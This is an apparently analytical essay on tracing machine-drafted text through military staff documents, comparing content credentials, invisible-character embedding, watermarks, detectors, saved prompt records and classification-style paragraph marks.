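To sign a file, software lists statements about it, such as which program created it and how people have edited it. It then computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. It turns the statements and the hash into a signature with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. A reader's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a recognized authority shows whose key it is. If someone later changes "likely" to "will",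 the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

A failed check shows that the file changed, but not which word. An editing program that supports the standard can add a signed entry for each edit, so readers can follow the file's history. On a staff, every officer who changes the file would need such a program. A valid signature doesn't make the content true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. The planning officer in the brigade example could have put a valid signature on "now refueled".

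The National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Canada and Britain published advice on this technology in January 2025. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) tells organizations to start by keeping metadata unaltered while they receive, store and distribute files, though it says this may be a significant challenge for some. It also recommends storing originals securely, preferably in a read-only format, so that staff can find them if a copy loses its credentials. Networks without an internet connection, which include many classified ones, may need to obtain major publishers' certificates in advance.

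For extra protection, organizations can use what the agencies call Durable Content Credentials. These add a watermark and a fingerprint (an identifier computed from the content), so software can look up the credentials after someone strips them from the file. In recent experiments, people recovered credentials even from printed images. The public affairs instruction recommends durable credentials for the department's photographs and other visual material, whether or not anyone used AI, but makes no similar recommendation for text.

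According to the NSA, developers have tested credentials less on text than on any other medium. Young and colleagues add that signed metadata works for text only inside formats that support it, such as Office documents and PDFs. Because the credentials are attached to the file, an officer can keep them by forwarding an annex as a file, but loses them by copying a paragraph into a slide deck. They don't normally appear on a printout, and they are also lost when a briefer reads the text aloud.

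Ordinary office software doesn't fill this gap yet. Microsoft's *Add watermarks to content generated or altered by using AI* describes marks for images, video and audio in Office products but doesn't mention text. Defense Department customers can't use the setting that turns on visible and audible marks for video and audio.

### Credentials made of invisible characters

C2PA has tried to solve the copying problem by putting the credentials into the text itself. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard computers use to encode text, explains the method. Unicode includes 256 invisible characters, called variation selectors, which are normally used to choose between versions of a visible symbol. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write any credential as a string of invisible characters, one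 for each byte. A 2,000-byte credential would add 2,000 invisible characters to a paragraph of perhaps 600 visible ones.

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is free software for doing this, from a company that also sells signing services. Encypher advertises that the characters survive copying and pasting, but the software puts them at the end of the text, so an officer who copies only the middle sentence leaves them behind. If the officer copies the whole paragraph and then shortens it, the characters remain but the signature no longer matches. When a planning officer merges two marked paragraphs into one document, the software reports the second mark as a fault.

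Constable and Hadley also object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for these characters, though they concede that it is unlikely to interfere with searching. A more practical worry for a headquarters is that security software may remove hidden characters when text moves between networks, since hidden data can be used to smuggle information out.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer builds into a model's word choices. In one common design, the software splits the possible next words into two halves before the model picks each word, using a secret key and the preceding words to decide which words go in which half. It then slightly raises the probability of the words in one half. Readers don't notice, because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. Someone with the key can repeat the split at every word and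 count how often the text used a word from that half.

Text written without the key should use favored words about half the time, or about 100 times in 200 words. Chance would rarely move that count by more than about 14 either way. If the watermarked model picks favored words 65 percent of the time, it would use about 130. Ordinary writing would reach 130 less than once in 50,000 tries, so the watermark would be easy to detect.

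A slide has far too little text for a detector to identify a watermark reliably, even with a good key. The bullet "14th Bde refueled, ready to attack in 72 hrs" has nine words. If a watermarked model had written it, about six would be words the watermark favors, but ordinary writing of the same length would contain six or more of them about a quarter of the time.

Young and colleagues also find, from published tests, that text watermarks perform worse on short passages and may produce high error rates in many situations. Rewriting the text weakens the watermark too. This seriously limits their use on a staff, because officers shorten and reword text every time they turn an estimate into a summary.

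A watermark is a pattern in the words themselves, so it survives some changes that destroy metadata. An officer can copy a long passage, retype it exactly or print it, and anyone who gets the words back into a computer can test them. A word-for-word transcript of a spoken briefing could also carry the watermark. However, the staff would need to know whether the models on GenAI.mil watermark their text at all, and would need each developer's key or detector. A positive result would show only that a model chose the words. If a captain wrote a paragraph from patrol reports and asked a model to polish it, the watermark could be as strong as in a paragraph the model made up.

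### Detectors that guess from the text

AI-text detectors work without a key or any cooperation from the language model's developer. Some are trained on many human and machine texts until they can tell the two apart fairly well. Others measure how predictable each word is to a model, because machine text tends to contain fewer surprising words.

These detectors have no single error rate, because their accuracy varies with the model that wrote the text, the length of the passage and the kind of writing. A rate measured on student essays may be badly wrong for an intelligence annex. Staff writing follows fixed formats and repeats the same phrases, which could make a careful human paragraph look machine-made. The NSA expects detection to remain "a cat and mouse game" as models improve, so an error rate measured last year may no longer hold.

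Even a good detector would wrongly flag some human writing. Suppose it flags 90 percent of machine-written paragraphs and 5 percent of human ones. In a 40-paragraph annex with four machine-written paragraphs, it would correctly flag 3.6 paragraphs and wrongly flag 1.8 on average, so a third of its flags would be false. If people wrote all 40 paragraphs, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1 percent would still leave a 33 percent chance.

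When an officer's own writing is wrongly flagged as machine-drafted, that officer has to convince a superior that no machine drafted it, which is hard to prove. Officers might keep notes and drafts just to have evidence, which would be a poor use of time during an operation.

False flags become less of a problem when models write most of the text. If 32 of the 40 paragraphs are machine-written, the detector will correctly flag about 29 and wrongly flag fewer than one. But it will also miss about three, so about 30 percent of the roughly eleven unflagged paragraphs will be machine-written. The commander would have about 29 flagged paragraphs and nothing to show which contain unsupported claims.

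A detector can examine any text, so copying and printing don't defeat it, but short bullets do, for much the same reason they defeat a watermark. It may be most useful for making rough estimates across a whole headquarters. Even if the result for any one paper is unreliable, running it on several hundred old papers could show a chief of staff that far more of them contain machine text than carry a label.

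### Saved prompts and answers

A headquarters can also record how an officer produced a text without marking the text itself. Under the U.S. Army records memo of August 2025, owners of AI systems are to capture the entire exchange, including the prompt, the answer, later revisions and feedback, and the software should let an auditor trace each interaction. The memo is less clear about how much the owners have to keep permanently. One paragraph calls for them to retain all user interactions as official records, while the next calls for them to work out which parts qualify as records and to document their reasons.

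The memo applies to Army organizations, so it is unclear how far it binds whoever runs GenAI.mil for the whole department. The Army was also having trouble with its own software. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Garciga, who signed the memo, said suppliers such as Palantir and Salesforce had each added AI features in a different way. The Army was changing its contracts with them to keep its data secure and the safeguards turned on, but Garciga said, "I'm sure we're going to miss some things."

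A year later, the National Archives issued rules for every federal department. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), whether AI output is a federal record depends on how people use it, for example whether they rely on it in a decision, share it or store it in an agency's system. Using an AI tool doesn't by itself create a record. A prompt is probably a record if the agency has saved it in its own system and someone has circulated it or used it for official business. Uncirculated rough notes and early drafts generally aren't records, and neither are unused answers.

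In the brigade example, the action officer put the model's answer into the running estimate and passed it on, so the answer is probably a record, but the headquarters may not keep the original exchange. The National Archives allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. A headquarters could plausibly treat the prompt and raw answer as intermediary records and delete them once the estimate was finished. The estimate would follow the usual schedule for such documents, because "the fact that AI was used is secondary."

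This makes sense for managing an enormous archive, but it could remove what a reviewer needs, since the saved exchange may be the only evidence of where the brigade estimate's 65 percent came from. The intelligence rules at least set a minimum period for keeping short-lived sources. The Army memo suggests keeping more than the National Archives requires, and Army units would be wise to read it that way.

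A saved exchange of prompts and answers is kept separately from the text, so the changes that destroy metadata can't damage it. But the commander looking at the slide also sees no sign that it exists, and a reviewer who suspects a problem may have to search thousands of exchanges for the phrase "72 hours". The public may have a more clearly defined route to the exchange than the commander has. According to the Army memo, prompts and answers that count as public records fall under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, though classified ones are exempt. No rule requires anyone to send the exchange to the commander with the annex.

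The table shows how each technique fares in the four situations.

| Technique | Paragraph copied into a new document | Shortened and retyped on a slide | Printed | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description field or file credentials | Lost | Lost | Normally not visible | Lost |
| Invisible characters | Kept if the end of the text is included | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Watermark | Kept in a long passage | Too little text to detect | Kept in the words | Kept only in an exact transcript |
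| Detector | Still works on a long passage | Too little text to judge | Works once someone scans the page | Needs a transcript |
| Saved prompt and answer | Safe, but no link to the text | Safe, but no link to the text | Safe, but no link to the text | Safe, but no link to the text |

The shortened slide defeats every technique that relies on the text or the file, and it may be the only version the commander sees.

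### How classification marks reach the slide

Staffs already carry classification marks from document to document, through summaries and onto slides. A paragraph that contains secret information begins with "(S)", and an unclassified one begins with "(U)". When an officer turns a secret paragraph into a slide bullet, the bullet gets an "(S)" too. The slide in the brigade example had no room for a fuel assumption, but it would have had room for a three-character mark.

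The rule comes from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still the basis of the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government. Each classified document must show which portions are classified and at what level. Anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarizes classified information must carry the relevant markings into the new document and, if the information comes from several sources, list them there.

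Derivative marking covers rewording as well as copying. ClearanceJobs' *What you need to know about derivative classification* (2020) quotes the National Archives' definition, which includes "paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. The article's first example is an employee who condenses four documents at different classification levels into a one-page briefing for a supervisor. Staff officers do much the same when they write an executive summary.

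The mark survives this treatment largely because it applies to the information. An officer can replace every word of a secret paragraph and the result is still secret. Under the order, information stays classified even when someone has left off other required markings, so an editor gains nothing by dropping them. A watermark is tied to the wording and a credential to the file, so neither carries over when an officer writes a new sentence in a new document.

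The classification order also puts the duty to mark a new document on the right person, the one who makes it. That person must be identifiable by name and position, or by a personal identifier. The Army and Marine guidance on AI instead puts the duty on whoever operates the tool. Under the order's rule, the section chief in the brigade example would have been responsible for marking the annex, and the planning officer for marking the summary.

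Marking each paragraph keeps the information close to the claim it describes. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires each portion to show its own classification level and not that of any other portion. One secret sub-bullet doesn't make the bullet above it secret, although it can raise the classification of the whole document. When an editor moves a paragraph, its mark moves too, while a note at the bottom of the page would stay where it was.

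Training and penalties support the habit. People who apply derivative markings must take training at least every two years. Those who miss it lose their authority to apply the markings until they complete it, unless they get a waiver. The order also provides for sanctions against people who fail to classify information properly or to protect it. Officers therefore learn about these marks early in their careers and keep hearing about them.

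Software could also, in principle, carry an AI label from an annex into a summary. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Office products, does something similar with the sensitivity labels that organizations attach to files. According to Microsoft, when Copilot writes something new from several labeled files, it automatically applies the highest-priority label among them, replacing any lower one that the user chose by hand. If it can't apply the label, the text isn't added to the document. An AI label carried this way would still be lost if an officer read the annex on one screen and typed a bullet on another.

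### A paragraph mark for machine text

A headquarters could adapt the rule by giving each saved exchange a number. If the exchange about the 14th Brigade is number 17, the action officer would put "(M17)" after the estimate. The "M" would mean that a model supplied the claim and nobody has yet confirmed it from a source. Anyone who used the claim in a new document would have to keep the mark, even if they completely reworded the sentence.

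The provenance mark should stay separate from the classification marking, because the executive order requires classification markings to follow standard formats. A line on a slide could read "(U) 14th Bde could attack in 72 hrs (M17)." Before the briefing, the officer presenting the slide could say, "The 72 hours is a model's estimate that we haven't confirmed." This wouldn't be unusual, since briefers commonly announce the classification aloud.

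The mark wouldn't have stopped the planning officer from changing "assuming it has received fuel" to "now refueled", but it would have given the commander a reason to ask about the figure and a number to look up. Record 17 contains the model's original answer, which in this example includes the fuel assumption. Without such a number, a saved exchange has no link to the text that came from it.

Claims in the same paragraph may need different marks. If a sergeant has confirmed the convoy sighting in report 12 but nobody has checked the 72-hour figure, the sighting gets "(rpt 12)" and the figure gets "(M17)". A sentence that depends on both claims needs both marks. Staff shouldn't put an overall "M" at the top of the document, as they do with the highest classification, because nearly every large plan would have one.

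The hardest objection is that edited text has no clear point at which it stops being machine text. An officer might change a word, then a sentence, then the order of the argument, and two reasonable officers would disagree about which edit made the paragraph human. Classification avoids this problem because editing a secret doesn't make it less secret. Classification ends on a set date or when someone with the authority decides to end it.

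A staff could also keep the mark on machine text until an officer completes a defined check. An officer who found the claim in a report or manual would replace "(M17)" with the number of that source. For a forecast such as the 65 percent, the mark would stay until the section had worked through the reports and made its own estimate. The amount of editing wouldn't matter. However, the mark would no longer identify everything a model wrote, because a sentence would lose its "M" once an officer confirmed it. A headquarters that also wanted to study how its officers use AI would need to keep the saved exchanges.

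Over-marking is a more practical worry. If a commander punishes officers for leaving off an "M" but never for adding one needlessly, they will soon put it on everything, including claims they have checked, and readers will stop noticing it. The classification system has the same bias. Under the order, training must emphasize avoiding over-classification, officials must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, and people who challenge a marking are protected. These measures suggest that the problem is persistent.

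A staff could borrow the right to challenge a mark. Any editor who thought an "M" was unnecessary could look up the source and cite it in place of the mark, which would improve the document as well as tidy it. The rule about doubt should probably be reversed, though, so that a figure is marked when an officer can't remember whether it came from a report or a model. The officer doesn't know what supports the figure, and the mark warns readers of that.

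Marks also take time. Typing "(M17)" takes a few seconds, so most of the time would go to training and record-keeping. If half a million regular users each took an hour of training every two years, the department would spend about 250,000 hours a year on it, or about 120 full-time jobs. Adding ten minutes to the existing classification course would take about a sixth of that time and would reach people who are already used to paragraph marks. In an emergency, a staff could mark only the two or three claims that the decision depends on.

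A rule requiring an "M" on machine-drafted text would be enforced less strictly than the rules for marking classified information. Disclosing a secret can end a career, and security officers look for missing classification marks. A missing "M" normally causes no visible harm, and a reader can't tell from the slide that anything is missing. If one commander invents the mark, the next headquarters also doesn't have to keep it, and an editor there may delete it as clutter.

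A chief of staff could use saved exchanges to check compliance. Each month, the chief could pick ten answers that officers had used and trace them into the annexes and slides. If officers were dropping the mark from one answer in five, the chance of catching at least one missing mark would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The chief could then ask the editor who dropped it whether the format had left no room, which is easier to fix than carelessness.
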